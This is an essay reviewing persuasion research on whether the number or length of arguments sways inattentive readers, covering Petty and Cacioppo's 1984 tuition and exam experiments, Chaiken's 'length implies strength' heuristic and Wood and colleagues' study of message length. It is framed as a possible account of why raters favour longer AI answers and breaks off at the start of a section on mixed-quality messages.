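# The number of arguments as a persuasion cue, and whether it explains ratings of longer AI answers

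## The elaboration likelihood model and its prediction about the number of arguments

The elaboration likelihood model is a theory of persuasion in social psychology, developed by the American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo from the late 1970s onwards. Earlier persuasion research had produced contradictory results. An expert speaker, for instance, increased agreement in some experiments, made no difference in others and reduced it in a few. Petty and Cacioppo proposed that the effect of such a feature depends on how carefully the audience is thinking. The model predicts that people respond to the quality of the arguments in a message when they think carefully, and to the number of arguments when they don't. People who rate AI answers often prefer longer ones with more points, and one possible reason is that they respond to the number of points, as this prediction from the 1980s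 describes.

Suppose a university is considering raising tuition fees. One student attends that university and would have to pay the increase, while another attends a similar university elsewhere and would not. Each reads a statement that gives either three or nine reasons for the rise. The student who would pay has cause to check the reasons, so six extra ones should make the statement more persuasive only if they are good. The other student may notice only that there are many reasons, in which case nine should win more agreement than three even if all nine are poor. Petty and Cacioppo reported two experiments along these lines in 1984, and the results broadly fitted the prediction.

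### Attitudes, elaboration and the two routes

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) sets out the theory in seven postulates, two of which are relevant to the number of arguments. In this theory, an attitude is a general evaluation of a person, object or issue, such as how far a student favours a tuition rise. Persuasion is any attitude change that results from exposure to a message.

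Elaboration is careful thinking about the information in a message that is relevant to the merits of its position. A reader who elaborates compares an argument with what she already knows, works out its implications, and judges whether it supports the conclusion. Elaboration runs along a continuum from no thought about the arguments to a full examination of every one.

Elaboration differs from effort, and Petty and Cacioppo illustrate the difference with an exam. A student who has studied relates each question to what he knows about the subject. A student who has not studied may also work hard, but he uses rules about how tests work, such as that "a" is seldom the right answer, or that "c" has already come up twice, so he should try "b". He hardly thinks about the subject. Similarly, a reader who carefully counts the reasons in a message is making an effort but hardly thinking about their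 content.

Whether people elaborate depends on their motivation and their ability. Researchers usually change motivation in these experiments through involvement, meaning how far the issue affects the reader's own outcomes. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri a recorded message in favour of a compulsory exam for final-year students. They told half of the students that the new policies would begin the following year and the other half that they would begin in ten years, when none of them would still be there. Distraction and a lack of knowledge about the topic both lower ability. Someone who wants to get the answer right but cannot follow the arguments may also have to rely on simpler signs.

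In Petty and Cacioppo's model, attitudes can change through a central route, in which people weigh the arguments, or a peripheral route, in which a simple cue shifts their agreement without such scrutiny. A peripheral cue is a feature of the message or its setting. Some cues work through feeling, as when pleasant scenery in an advertisement makes people feel better about the product. Others allow a quick inference, such as assuming that an expert is probably right. Petty and Cacioppo's diagram of the model lists the number of arguments among the cues, along with attractive and expert sources.

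Whether a list of reasons works as a cue depends on the reader. Petty and Cacioppo imagine an advertisement for an invented cigarette brand that lists twenty reasons why the brand is best. A smoker over fifty who worries about tar might read the twenty statements closely, and if they contain good evidence about health, any change in his attitude will come by the central route. A teenager who does not smoke has no use for the statements, but she may still think a little better of the brand for a moment, only because she believes there are many arguments in its favour.

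### Strong and weak arguments

Experimenters cannot directly observe elaboration, so Petty and Cacioppo varied the quality of the arguments and checked whether readers' agreement changed. If readers agree as much with poor arguments as with good ones, they probably have not weighed them.

This requires a way to tell good arguments from poor ones in advance. The researchers write candidate arguments and ask pretest readers to think about them and write down what comes to mind. Judges then sort these thoughts into favourable, unfavourable and neutral ones, a procedure known as thought listing. An argument counts as strong if it produces mostly favourable thoughts and weak if it produces mostly unfavourable ones. In the tuition materials, a strong argument was that the extra money would buy books for the library, and a weak one was that it would pay for trees and shrubs on campus. Both support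 the same conclusion, so a reader who only counted arguments would give them equal credit.

The exam messages of Petty and colleagues show the same contrast. One strong argument cited evidence that such exams had reversed a decline in achievement scores at other universities. One weak argument was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Both messages had eight arguments and were equally long, and pretest readers found them equally easy to follow. With the number of arguments fixed, argument quality made more difference to students who expected the exam to start the following year, while the supposed source's expertise made more difference to those who expected it in ten years.

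Many later researchers tested the model with Petty and Cacioppo's materials, according to *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), a conference paper about those arguments. Critics object that the method defines argument quality by its effects. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken add, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, that it conflates how desirable a consequence is with how probable it is. An argument that is weak by this method's definition is worse than a neutral one because readers who think about it tend to argue against it, so giving them more weak arguments may well reduce their agreement.

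### Three ways the number of arguments can work

The third of the seven postulates is that a feature of a message or its setting can affect attitudes in three ways: as an argument, as a peripheral cue, or by changing how much and how favorably people think about the message. The number of arguments can affect attitudes in all three ways.

The number of arguments affects persuasion through their content when a careful reader treats each added reason as further information about the merits. Nine sound reasons for a tuition rise make a better case than three, so a reader persuaded by them has not been misled.

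The number of arguments works as a cue when readers use the count to decide whether to agree. Petty and Briñol (2008), in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, write that people with little motivation or ability to think might count the arguments and agree more when there are more of them, however cogent they are. Petty sums up this inference as "More is Better" in his lecture slides, *The Elaboration Likelihood Model*.

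The number of arguments can also change how much readers think. A reader who was about to skim may take a long list of reasons as a sign that the matter deserves attention. The psychologist Shelly Chaiken reported some evidence for this in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980). She gave students either two or six arguments, and those who read six rated the topic as more important, said they wanted to be better informed about it and reported putting more effort into reading. These are mostly students' own reports, and six arguments take longer to read in any case. Still, the results make it risky to assume that an experimenter can add arguments without changing elaboration. Petty's slides place this kind of influence in the middle of the continuum, where people are unsure whether a message is worth their time.

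Under the sixth postulate, cues become relatively more important as motivation or ability to process the arguments falls, and relatively less important as scrutiny rises. These are differences of degree. Most readers in an experiment give the arguments some thought, and Petty and Cacioppo do not claim that cues start to matter only when that thinking stops.

### Chaiken's rule that length implies strength

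Chaiken developed a similar theory. She distinguished systematic processing, in which people evaluate the arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they apply simple rules learned from experience, such as that experts can usually be believed or that people generally agree with people they like. These rules take less effort than evaluating the arguments but are less reliable, so she expected people to use them when it mattered little whether they were right.

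In 1980 Chaiken classed the number of arguments as message content, which only systematic readers would notice, rather than as something readers would judge by a simple rule. In her first experiment, 183 students (after exclusions) each read an interview in which a likable or unlikable university administrator gave two or six arguments for a position. Students who expected a later discussion of the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two. The number of arguments had no significant effect among students who expected to discuss something else.

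Petty and colleagues objected that this manipulation was ambiguous. A student who had not thought about any of the arguments would still know whether there had been a few or a lot, and might side with the position that had more arguments. Both of Chaiken's manipulations, the likable speaker and the longer list, could therefore have worked as cues. The prediction about the number of arguments came from this objection.

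Chaiken's experiment gives little reason to say that uninvolved readers ignore the number of arguments. Averaged over the two speakers, the uninvolved students moved about 2.3 points on a 15-point scale after six arguments and about 1.5 after two. The involved students moved about 3.0 and 1.3, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = .24).

By 1982 Chaiken had extended her account to surface features of the message. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) explain this account in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*. Over the years, people may have found that compelling messages tend to be longer and more detailed than weak ones, and so learned the rule that length implies strength. A person who applies this rule will find long messages more persuasive than short ones.

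Chaiken's heuristic processing is narrower than the peripheral route. It covers only the use of rules, whereas the peripheral route covers any attitude change that bypasses the arguments, including conditioning, where a feeling becomes attached to an object without the person drawing any inference. Petty and Cacioppo therefore treat her heuristics as one of several mechanisms within the peripheral route. Both theories still hold that people are persuaded in two qualitatively different ways, which Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) dispute in *Persuasion by a Single Route*.

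The heuristic account is the more specific of the two about the number of arguments, because it gives a reason why the cue should exist. If people trust length because longer messages have tended to be better in their experience, then people who have read a lot of padded prose should trust it less. However, Chaiken's rule is about length, and a longer message does not necessarily contain more arguments.

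### What the model predicts, with a worked illustration

When elaboration is low, adding arguments should raise agreement whether they are strong or weak. When elaboration is high, adding strong arguments should raise agreement, but adding weak ones should raise it only a little or lower it. According to Petty and Briñol, adding weak reasons to a case helps when readers treat the reasons as a cue and hurts when they process them as arguments.

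A small formula shows how the two influences can combine. It is an illustration only and forms no part of Petty and Cacioppo's theory:

agreement = e × (sum of argument values) + (1 − e) × c × n

Here e is elaboration, between 0 and 1, n is the number of arguments, and c is the credit an uncritical reader gives each argument just for being there, set at 0.3. Each strong argument counts as +1 and each weak one as −1. For nine weak arguments and a reader who barely thinks about them (e = 0.1), the first term is 0.1 × (−9) = −0.9 and the second is 0.9 × 0.3 × 9 = 2.43, so the total is 1.53.

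| Reader | Arguments | Three arguments | Nine arguments | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low elaboration (e = 0.1) | Strong | 1.11 | 3.33 | +2.22 |
| Low elaboration (e = 0.1) | Weak | 0.51 | 1.53 | +1.02 |
| High elaboration (e = 0.9) | Strong | 2.79 | 8.37 | +5.58 |
| High elaboration (e = 0.9) | Weak | −2.61 | −7.83 | −5.22 |

In the rows with strong arguments, agreement rises for both kinds of reader, and it rises more for the careful reader, who is not relying on the count. An experimenter who adds strong arguments and finds more agreement therefore learns almost nothing about whether people counted them. The predictions for the two kinds of reader diverge in the rows with weak arguments, so a test of the number-of-arguments cue needs weak arguments, or at least some independent measure of quality.

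Readers with low elaboration may still think about the arguments a little. In this example, each added weak argument lowers persuasion by e and raises it by (1 − e) × 0.3, so adding weak arguments increases persuasion only while e is below about 0.23. A reader who gives the arguments even moderate thought is already above that threshold. The threshold depends entirely on the invented value of c, so it is not an estimate, but it suggests why experiments with slightly different audiences might get opposite results.

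The size of the penalty depends just as heavily on how bad the weak arguments are. If a weak argument were worth +0.1 instead of −1, the careful reader's agreement would rise from 0.36 with three arguments to 1.08 with nine. The prediction for weak arguments under high elaboration must therefore allow for a small gain as well as a loss.

The formula also holds e fixed while n changes, an assumption that the results from Chaiken's students give reason to doubt. Suppose that nine arguments catch the attention of an uninvolved reader and raise e from 0.1 to 0.3. If the arguments are weak, agreement falls from 0.51 for three to −0.81 for nine. The longer list reduces agreement even though the reader began with no stake in the issue, because it leads her to examine the arguments.

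### Four things "longer" can mean

Researchers have lengthened messages in several ways, and the model does not give the same prediction for all of them.

A longer message can contain more distinct arguments. The prediction is about this change, which Chaiken tested by comparing six arguments with two. Adding arguments also adds words unless the experimenter shortens each argument, so a reader who judges by length and a reader who counts arguments will respond alike. Wood and colleagues, for instance, cite Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 comparison of nine arguments with three as support for the rule that length implies strength.

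A message can also spend more words on each argument. Wood and colleagues kept the count at three and wrote a long and a short version of every argument. The long arguments averaged about 160 words and the short ones about 80. If uninvolved readers count reasons, both versions should persuade them equally, but Chaiken's rule implies that the longer version should persuade them more.

Repeating an argument makes a message longer without adding a reason. Petty and Cacioppo list repetition among the things that affect a person's ability to process a message, and Petty's slides associate it with more thinking. On that view, hearing an argument again gives people another chance to examine it, which should help strong arguments and harm weak ones. Repetition might also work as a cue if a careless reader takes a restated argument for a new one.

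More detail is the hardest of the four to interpret. Figures, sources and examples lengthen an argument but may also improve it, so a careful reader can have good reason to prefer the detailed version. Wood and colleagues' long arguments were more detailed as well as wordier, but pretest readers rated the long and short versions as similar in strength. Without such a check, an experimenter who adds detail may change the quality of the arguments as well as the length of the message.

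## The two 1984 experiments by Petty and Cacioppo

Petty and Cacioppo published the two experiments in a 1984 article, *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*. Social psychologists already knew that adding arguments tends to make a message more persuasive. They attributed this to elaboration, since more arguments give people more to think about and good arguments produce more favourable thoughts. Petty and Cacioppo suggested that extra arguments could also work as a cue for people who were hardly thinking about the message. *petty cacioppo 特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* (2016), a Japanese summary of the article, calls it a simple but reasonable rule to assume that the larger number is right. The rule also fits the first postulate of the elaboration likelihood model, that people want their attitudes to be correct, because someone who goes by the number of arguments still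 wants to be right but spends little effort on it.

The exam experiment was the article's main study, and the tuition experiment was preliminary. Petty and Cacioppo varied involvement, argument quality and the number of arguments in both experiments, but combined quality and number differently in each.

| | Tuition experiment | Exam experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Higher tuition fees | A compulsory exam before graduation |
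| High involvement | At the students' own university | Starting the following year |
| Low involvement | At a distant but comparable university | Starting in ten years |
| Messages | Three strong arguments, three weak ones, or all six | Three strong, nine strong, three weak or nine weak arguments |
| Conditions | 6 | 8 |

### The tuition experiment

Each student read one of the three messages about a proposed tuition rise and then reported their attitude towards it. According to Petty, students who read about their own university judged the rise on the merits of the arguments, while those who read about the distant university counted the arguments and inferred that "More is Better". Petty concludes that people can process the same information differently depending on how relevant it is to them.

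This experiment is informative because the six-argument message mixes three strong arguments with three weak ones. It has more arguments than the message with three strong ones, but they are worse on average. Readers who count the arguments should therefore prefer the six-argument message, while readers who weigh their quality will usually prefer the three strong ones, although that depends on how they treat a weak argument and how they combine their judgements.

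| How the reader responds | Expected order of agreement |
|---|---|
| Counts the arguments | Six > three strong = three weak |
| Adds up their merits, and holds weak ones against the proposal | Three strong > six > three weak |
| Adds up their merits, and ignores weak ones | Three strong = six > three weak |
| Adds up their merits, and gives weak ones a little credit | Six > three strong > three weak |
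| Averages their merits | Three strong > six > three weak |

In every row, the six arguments rank above the three weak ones, so comparing those two messages doesn't distinguish between the readers. Comparing the six arguments with the three strong ones is more useful, because the longer message contains the same strong arguments and adds only weak ones. If agreement rises, the weak arguments must have helped in some way.

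A careful reader might still give the weak arguments a little credit and so agree most with the six, as in the fourth row. This is why the experiment also needs the two short messages, which have the same number of arguments. A reader who only counts will agree equally with both, but one who weighs the arguments will agree more with the strong ones. The clearest sign of counting is therefore that readers agree most with the six arguments and about equally with the two short messages.

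Real readers probably do some of both. Using the illustrative formula from the previous section with the same invented values, the six arguments score 1.62 for a reader who barely thinks about them (e = 0.1), the three strong ones 1.11 and the three weak ones 0.51. For a careful reader (e = 0.9), the scores are 0.18, 2.79 and −2.61. The six-argument message therefore ranks first for the inattentive reader but second for the careful one. The inattentive reader also slightly prefers the strong arguments to the weak ones, so a small difference between the two short messages would not rule out that readers were counting arguments.

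The experiment can also separate counting from other ways of saving effort. In his slides, Petty lists relying on the first plausible piece of evidence as another low-effort strategy, and gives evaluating only the first few pieces as an example of moderate effort. A student who judges only the first three arguments should find the six-argument message as persuasive as the three strong arguments if the strong ones come first, and no more persuasive than the three weak ones if the weak ones come first. A student who stops at the first plausible argument would find one in both the six-argument message and the message with three strong arguments. Of these three strategies, only counting gives a student a reason to prefer the six-argument message to both shorter ones.

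The involvement manipulation in this experiment is less well controlled than the messages. When the proposal concerns their own university, students would have to pay the higher fees, but they also know more about the place. They might know whether the library really lacks books or whether the campus needs more trees, which makes the arguments easier to judge. In the model, knowledge is part of a person's ability to elaborate, which is separate from motivation, so the manipulation may change both ability and motivation.

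Students who would have to pay higher fees at their own university also have a reason to look for faults in the case for a rise. Petty and Cacioppo allow for this kind of bias in the fifth postulate of *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, under which some features of a situation make people's thoughts more favourable or unfavourable. A general dislike of higher fees would lower agreement with all three messages, but it would not explain why these students distinguished between good and bad arguments.

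### The exam experiment

For the exam experiment, Petty and Cacioppo randomly assigned 168 university students to the eight conditions, an average of 21 per condition. The students read a message in favour of a compulsory exam before graduation. Petty and Cacioppo told some that the exam would begin the following year and others that it would begin in ten years. Petty and colleagues had used the same topic and delay in 1981, when every message had eight arguments, but the 1984 experiment also varied the number of arguments.

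Changing the starting date has an advantage over changing the university, because all the students read about a policy at the same kind of institution and should be about equally familiar with it. The delay mainly changes whether the exam would apply to them, but it could also affect how they read some of the arguments. For example, a claim about graduates' job prospects may seem less certain when it concerns graduates ten years from now.

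Petty and Cacioppo used a pretest to choose the strong and weak arguments. They looked for arguments that differed in persuasiveness but were similar in other ways, such as how hard they were to understand. If the weak arguments had been harder to understand, the experimenters would have changed the students' ability to think about the message as well as the quality of its arguments.

After reading, the students rated the exam on four nine-point scales (good to bad, beneficial to harmful, wise to foolish, and favourable to unfavourable) and then listed their thoughts. The scales measure a general evaluation of the exam, which is how Petty and Cacioppo define an attitude. The scales do not measure how well the message was argued, so a student could think the arguments were poor and still rate the exam a little higher after reading them.

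Among students who expected the exam in ten years, the number of arguments influenced attitudes but their quality did not. Quality did influence students who expected the exam the following year, while the number of arguments had no effect, at least when Petty and Cacioppo averaged over strong and weak arguments. *petty cacioppo 特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* gives the direction of these effects but not the means, so their size can't be judged from it.

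The number of arguments had no overall effect among the involved students because its effect depended on the arguments' quality. These students found nine strong arguments more persuasive than three, but nine weak arguments less persuasive than three, and the two effects largely cancelled out in the average. With the invented values in the previous section's formula, the careful reader similarly gains 5.58 from six more strong arguments and loses 5.22 from six more weak ones, so the average change is only +0.18. For the inattentive reader, the average is +1.62. An experimenter who ignored quality would therefore miss that careful readers respond more to the number of arguments than inattentive readers do.

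The Japanese summary treats this result as secondary to the experiment's main aim, but the result suggests that the involved students read beyond the first few arguments, since otherwise they could not have reacted differently to the longer messages. It also shows that the weak arguments hurt the case when students thought about them. If uninvolved students found nine such arguments more persuasive than three, they were probably not responding to the quality of the arguments.

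The most direct evidence for the number-of-arguments cue would therefore come from comparing two of the eight groups, the uninvolved students who read nine weak arguments and those who read three. If the groups were equal in size, this comparison would involve only 42 of the 168 students. The broader finding that number mattered and quality did not also includes the uninvolved students who read strong arguments. In principle, the strong arguments could have produced most of the rise. Quality should then have made some difference, because nine strong arguments would have persuaded students more than nine weak ones, but an experiment with small groups can miss such a difference.

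The result differs from what Shelly Chaiken (1980) found. In her first experiment, going from two arguments to six had no significant effect on uninvolved students, although their opinions moved slightly in the expected direction. Petty and Cacioppo also tripled the number of arguments, from three to nine, and did find an effect. One difference is that Chaiken's students could also base their opinions on whether the speaker was likable. In her second experiment, one argument from a likable speaker persuaded uninvolved students more than five arguments from an unlikable one. Involved students showed a slight tendency in the other direction.

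Petty and Cacioppo did not vary the speaker in either 1984 experiment. Their results therefore show that the number of arguments can influence uninvolved readers when other cues stay the same, but not how its influence compares with that of those cues. Chaiken's second experiment suggests that an appealing speaker can easily outweigh four extra arguments, at least for the speakers and arguments she used.

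The exam experiment also shows why researchers testing argument quality should give the strong and weak messages the same number of arguments, as in the 1981 experiment. If the strong message has more, they cannot tell whether readers noticed that its arguments were better or only that there were more of them.

### Counting and the thought listings

If uninvolved students counted the arguments instead of weighing them, argument quality would have little effect on their attitudes, and a larger number of arguments would make them more favourable because they took it as a sign that the exam was a good idea. Thought listings are much better suited to showing that students had not weighed the arguments than to showing that they had taken the number as a sign.

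If students weigh the arguments, strong and weak arguments should each produce the kinds of thoughts they produced in the pretest, and nine arguments should produce more of these thoughts than three. The students' attitudes should follow the balance between favourable and unfavourable thoughts. If students do not weigh the arguments, this balance should be similar for strong and weak messages and should predict attitudes less well.

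This second pattern would support the claim that uninvolved students did not examine the arguments. It would also fit students who judged the message by its length, assumed that its author was well informed, or gave the exam a middling rating without much thought. Evidence that students counted the arguments would have to be more specific. For example, the students who wrote that there seemed to be a lot of reasons for the exam might also be the ones who agreed with it.

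The absence of such remarks would not prove much either. A student can get the impression that there are many arguments without putting it into words, and may not know that it affected her rating. The students also rated the exam before they listed their thoughts, so some of them may have written down reasons that justified a rating they had already given. But listing thoughts first might have made uninvolved students think more about the arguments.

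The Japanese summary mentions the thought listing, but both it and Petty's slides on the tuition experiment report results only for attitudes. In these accounts, Petty and Cacioppo infer that uninvolved students used the number of arguments as a cue, because the number changed their attitudes toward the proposal and argument quality did not. Wood and colleagues are slightly more cautious when they cite the experiment, and describe the students as "apparently following heuristic processing rules."

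A memory test could provide more direct evidence. Students would estimate how many arguments they had read and then describe as many as they could. Those who counted should know whether there were few or many, even if they remember little of what the arguments said. The test would be most informative if students' estimates also predicted their agreement within each condition, where the actual number is the same for everyone. There is no mention of such a test in Petty's slides or the Japanese summary.

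The students may also have relied on a vague impression of quantity rather than an actual count. Petty describes the low-effort strategy as one where people "simply count the number of items of information," but people who care little about an exam are unlikely to finish a message knowing that it contained exactly nine arguments. They may notice only that the author had a lot to say. The attitude results would look the same in either case.

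### Other readings of the results

Both experiments changed message length along with the number of arguments, so students could have gotten a vague impression of quantity from the words as easily as from the arguments. The results therefore fit both Chaiken's rule that length implies strength and a rule about the number of arguments. An experimenter could separate the two rules by giving some students nine brief arguments and others three long ones, with the same total number of words.

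The longer message might also change what readers think of its author. The September 2025 abstract of *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) reports that people who receive more arguments see the source as more expert, but also as more intent on persuading them. An uninvolved student could therefore agree with a nine-argument message because its author seems to know the subject. This would still be persuasion by the peripheral route, since the student has not weighed the arguments, but the cue would be the author's apparent expertise rather than the number of arguments.

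The longer message may also give an inattentive reader more chances to find an argument he likes. If each weak argument has a 10% chance of appealing to him, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, with three arguments and 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%, with nine. Agreement could then rise sharply even if the reader had no idea how many arguments there were.

This explanation fits the rest of the results poorly. Strong arguments should appeal to an inattentive reader more often than weak ones. If each strong argument had an even chance of appealing, a reader would have an 87.5% chance of liking at least one of three, so strong messages should have persuaded uninvolved students much more than weak messages did. Petty and Cacioppo found no such effect of quality in the exam experiment. The explanation also fits the tuition experiment poorly, because three strong arguments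 would already give most readers something to like, and adding three weak ones should make little difference.

### The students, topics and arguments

Petty and Cacioppo randomly assigned students to conditions in the exam experiment, so the results are good evidence that the messages and the starting date caused the differences in attitude. The results are weaker evidence about other people and other messages, because everyone in the exam experiment was a university student and both topics were university policies that students would have reason to dislike. People who read about a medical treatment or a product may use other cues or have firmer opinions before they start.

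The number of different arguments is a separate limitation. In an experiment like this, experimenters usually use statistical tests that treat the students as a sample from a larger group, to judge whether other students would probably respond the same way, but treat the arguments as fixed. Testing 1,000 students with the same arguments would give a better estimate of the effect of those arguments, but would not show whether different ones would have the same effect. For that, experimenters need several sets of strong and weak arguments, preferably on several topics.

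The choice of arguments for the shorter messages can also affect the result. If an experimenter with nine weak arguments puts the three worst in the short version, the long version will be better on average as well as longer, and if the short version gets the three best, the long version will be worse on average. Giving different readers different sets of three, so that each argument appears equally often, would remove this problem.

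There is also some doubt about what distinguished the strong arguments from the weak ones. An experiment in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* suggested that Petty, Cacioppo and their associates had mixed argument strength with argument valence when they varied argument quality. This is close to Hustinx and colleagues' objection about probable and desirable consequences. A higher tuition fee might well pay for trees and shrubs, but a student may not think they are worth the money. Another argument could promise something valuable without giving any reason to expect it. Students might reject both, and the results for strong and weak messages do not show which kind of weakness the involved students noticed.

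This matters less for the uninvolved students, because the main finding for them is that argument quality made no clear difference. But it still makes it harder to predict which other arguments would produce the same results. For example, a list of pleasant but trivial benefits might be easier to accept at a glance than a list of doubtful claims, even if pretest readers had judged the two lists equally weak.

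Critics have also asked whether students in such experiments were highly involved. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes a study with a more immediate stake, in which students in the high-involvement condition could vote on the questions for their own final exam. The experimenters compared nine arguments with three and found no significant main effect on any measure. Their arguments turned out to be of moderate quality, so the study could not repeat the contrast between strong and weak arguments in Petty and Cacioppo's exam experiment. Still, involvement is a matter of degree, and an exam that begins the following year may matter less to a first-year student than to one about to graduate.

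The 1984 experiments also did not test another prediction of the model. Under its seventh postulate, attitudes formed by weighing arguments should last longer, resist later counterarguments better and predict behaviour better than attitudes based on a cue. If uninvolved students relied on the number of arguments, their more favourable view of the exam should have faded sooner than that of the involved students who had read nine strong arguments. Petty and Cacioppo measured attitudes right after the students had read the message, when both kinds of change would look the same on a nine-point scale. Measuring the same students' attitudes again a few weeks later could have shown whether the two groups had formed them in different ways.

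## Later experiments on message length, repetition and added weak arguments

The two 1984 experiments varied message length and the number of arguments together. The following year, Wood and colleagues published an experiment that varied length alone. Other researchers mixed weak arguments with strong ones, or showed people the same argument twice.

### More words for the same three arguments

Wood and colleagues expected people who knew little about a topic to judge a message by its length. They measured how much each student could recall about the topic, which affects the ability to elaborate, rather than trying to change how much students cared. In a first session, students at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee gave their opinions on seven issues, including environmental preservation. For each issue, they had two minutes to list facts they believed to be true and two minutes to list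 things they had done about it. The researchers counted the entries on preservation and divided 120 students into 39 with low recall (fewer than four entries), 41 with medium recall and 40 with high recall (more than six).

One or two weeks later, each student read an invented interview with a biology graduate student who said he was "not very strongly in favor of preservation." He gave either three strong or three weak arguments, in a short version or a long one with about twice as many words. One strong argument was that environmental regulations slow economic growth and increase unemployment. One weak argument was that a third world war would destroy most life on Earth, so future generations would not be around to appreciate the environment.

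The students then rated preservation from 1 (very favourable) to 15 (very unfavourable). Their average before reading was 2.18, so a higher score afterwards means the interview persuaded them. The scores below are adjusted for each student's initial opinion, and the last column averages the effect of length over strong and weak messages.

| Recall | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short | Effect of length |
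|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 | +1.49 |
| Medium | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 | +0.20 |
| High | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 | +0.12 |

Long messages persuaded the low-recall students more than short ones did (F(1,107) = 6.73, p < .05). Length made no significant difference in the other two groups. Among low-recall students, the extra words helped the weak message (+1.65) at least as much as the strong one (+1.33), so the added length probably did not work by making good arguments clearer. The most persuaded group still favoured preservation, averaging 5.86 on a scale whose midpoint is 8.

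The low-recall students had paid attention to the arguments. When Wood and colleagues asked them to summarise the three arguments, they got an average of 2.49 right, compared with 2.73 for high-recall students. They also noticed the difference in quality, rating the strong messages at about 10.5 out of 15 for validity and the weak ones at about 6.4. Yet the strong messages did not persuade them more and, if anything, persuaded them slightly less. Wood and colleagues suggest that these students judged quality from superficial signs, such as whether an argument cited statistics or a credible source, and had too little confidence in that judgement to base an opinion on it.

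Every version in this experiment had three arguments, so the result supports Chaiken's rule that length implies strength, but not the number-of-arguments cue. People might use both cues. But if extra words can persuade by themselves, they could have produced some or all of the effect that Petty and Cacioppo attributed to the number of arguments.

The number of arguments also depends on how the experimenter divides a message into arguments. The strong argument about regulation, for example, included separate claims about growth, unemployment, and money for worker safety and retirement benefits. If the long version made these claims stand out more, an inattentive student might have thought it gave more than three reasons. Wood and colleagues say that the two versions gave essentially the same information, but they do not report asking students how many reasons they had noticed.

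The evidence that length mattered more to students with low recall than to the others is weaker. The difference was not significant in a direct test (F(2,107) = 1.84, p < .17), and a test for a steady decline in the effect of length as recall increased was only marginal (p < .10). The twelve groups had between 8 and 14 students each. Rough 95% intervals for the effect of length, calculated from the means and the test statistic, are about 0.4 to 2.6 points for low-recall students and about −1.0 to 1.2 for high-recall students. Length could have swayed the high-recall students too, by as much as a point.

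The students already differed in recall before the experiment, so the low-recall group may also have differed from the others in other ways. A general trait such as talkativeness is an unlikely explanation, because Wood and colleagues found that recall about an unrelated topic, psychological research, did not predict opinion change on preservation. But the students with low recall may have cared less about preservation, since people in a pretest who could list more about it also tended to find it more involving (r = .51). Either a lack of knowledge or a lack of interest would reduce elaboration, so the experiment does not show which of them made students rely on length.

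Students also rated the speaker as more expert when his message was long (p = .05), so they may have agreed because they trusted him more. However, the low-recall students gave him almost the same rating after long and short messages, 10.73 and 10.74 for the strong arguments and 8.29 and 8.36 for the weak ones. The difference in ratings was largest among high-recall students, whose opinions hardly changed with length.

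The thought listings fit the idea that low-recall students judged the message as a whole, but they don't show that its length impressed these students. Coders counted general comments on the message, such as "He talked a lot," separately. Low-recall students wrote more of these comments than medium-recall students. But low-recall students who had read a long message wrote no more of them than those who had read a short one (about 1.6 and 1.7 comments on average).

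### More arguments, and opinions ten days later

Researchers had studied the number of arguments before 1984. Geiger (2004), in *Persuasive Strategies and Closing Arguments in a Trial Setting*, cites 1974 work by Calder, Insko and Yandell on the number of arguments in a lawyer's summation. A trial is an unusual setting to test the cue because jurors are supposed to weigh the case. If they do, extra arguments should persuade them mainly through their content, according to the elaboration likelihood model.

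In 1980 Chaiken found that six arguments persuaded involved students significantly more than two did (F(1,151) = 4.62), but the difference was not significant for the other students (F = 1.48). She made two versions of the short message, each with two arguments drawn at random from the six, which reduced the risk that the short message contained only the best or the worst arguments. She did not use separate sets of strong and weak arguments, so a rise in agreement could have come from the arguments' content or from their number.

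Chaiken also measured how long the effect lasted, which Petty and Cacioppo did not do in 1984. About ten days after the experiment, a caller claiming to run a campus opinion survey asked the students about the same proposals. The table shows how far the students' opinions had moved towards the speaker's position, averaged over the likable and unlikable speakers.

| Students and time | Six arguments | Two arguments | Difference |
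|---|---|---|---|
| Uninvolved, immediately | 2.29 | 1.47 | 0.82 |
| Uninvolved, about ten days later | 2.04 | 0.59 | 1.45 |
| Involved, immediately | 3.04 | 1.34 | 1.70 |
| Involved, about ten days later | 2.59 | 1.71 | 0.88 |

Among uninvolved students, the advantage of six arguments grew from 0.82 to 1.45 points, although according to the model it should have faded if they had used the number as a cue. The effect of the speaker's likability fit the prediction better. Uninvolved students who had read the likable speaker's message changed their opinions by 2.59 points at first but by only 1.65 by the time of the call, a significant decline.

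One possible explanation is that six arguments gave students more to remember. Immediately after reading, students who had seen six arguments recalled 2.81 of them on average, while those who had seen two recalled 1.56. Ten days later, an uninvolved student might have forgotten the speaker but still remembered a reason or two for the proposal. In that case, the number of arguments would have influenced even students with little at stake through the content of the arguments.

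The growing advantage among uninvolved students may be chance. The groups had only 20 to 26 students each, and Chaiken reports no significant change over time in the effect of the number of arguments. She also had to convert the telephone answers from a five-point scale to match the original fifteen-point one. Still, the results give no sign that the effect of extra arguments was especially short-lived.

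### Weak arguments alongside strong ones

In the tuition experiment, Petty and Cacioppo added weak arguments to strong ones, which raised the number of arguments but lowered their average quality. Later researchers used similar mixed messages to study how weak arguments affect a case.

Friedrich and Smith (1998), in *Suppressive Influence of Weak Arguments in Mixed-Quality Messages*, compared two explanations for why weak arguments can reduce the impact of stronger ones in the same message. Friedrich and three other colleagues had reported this effect in 1996.

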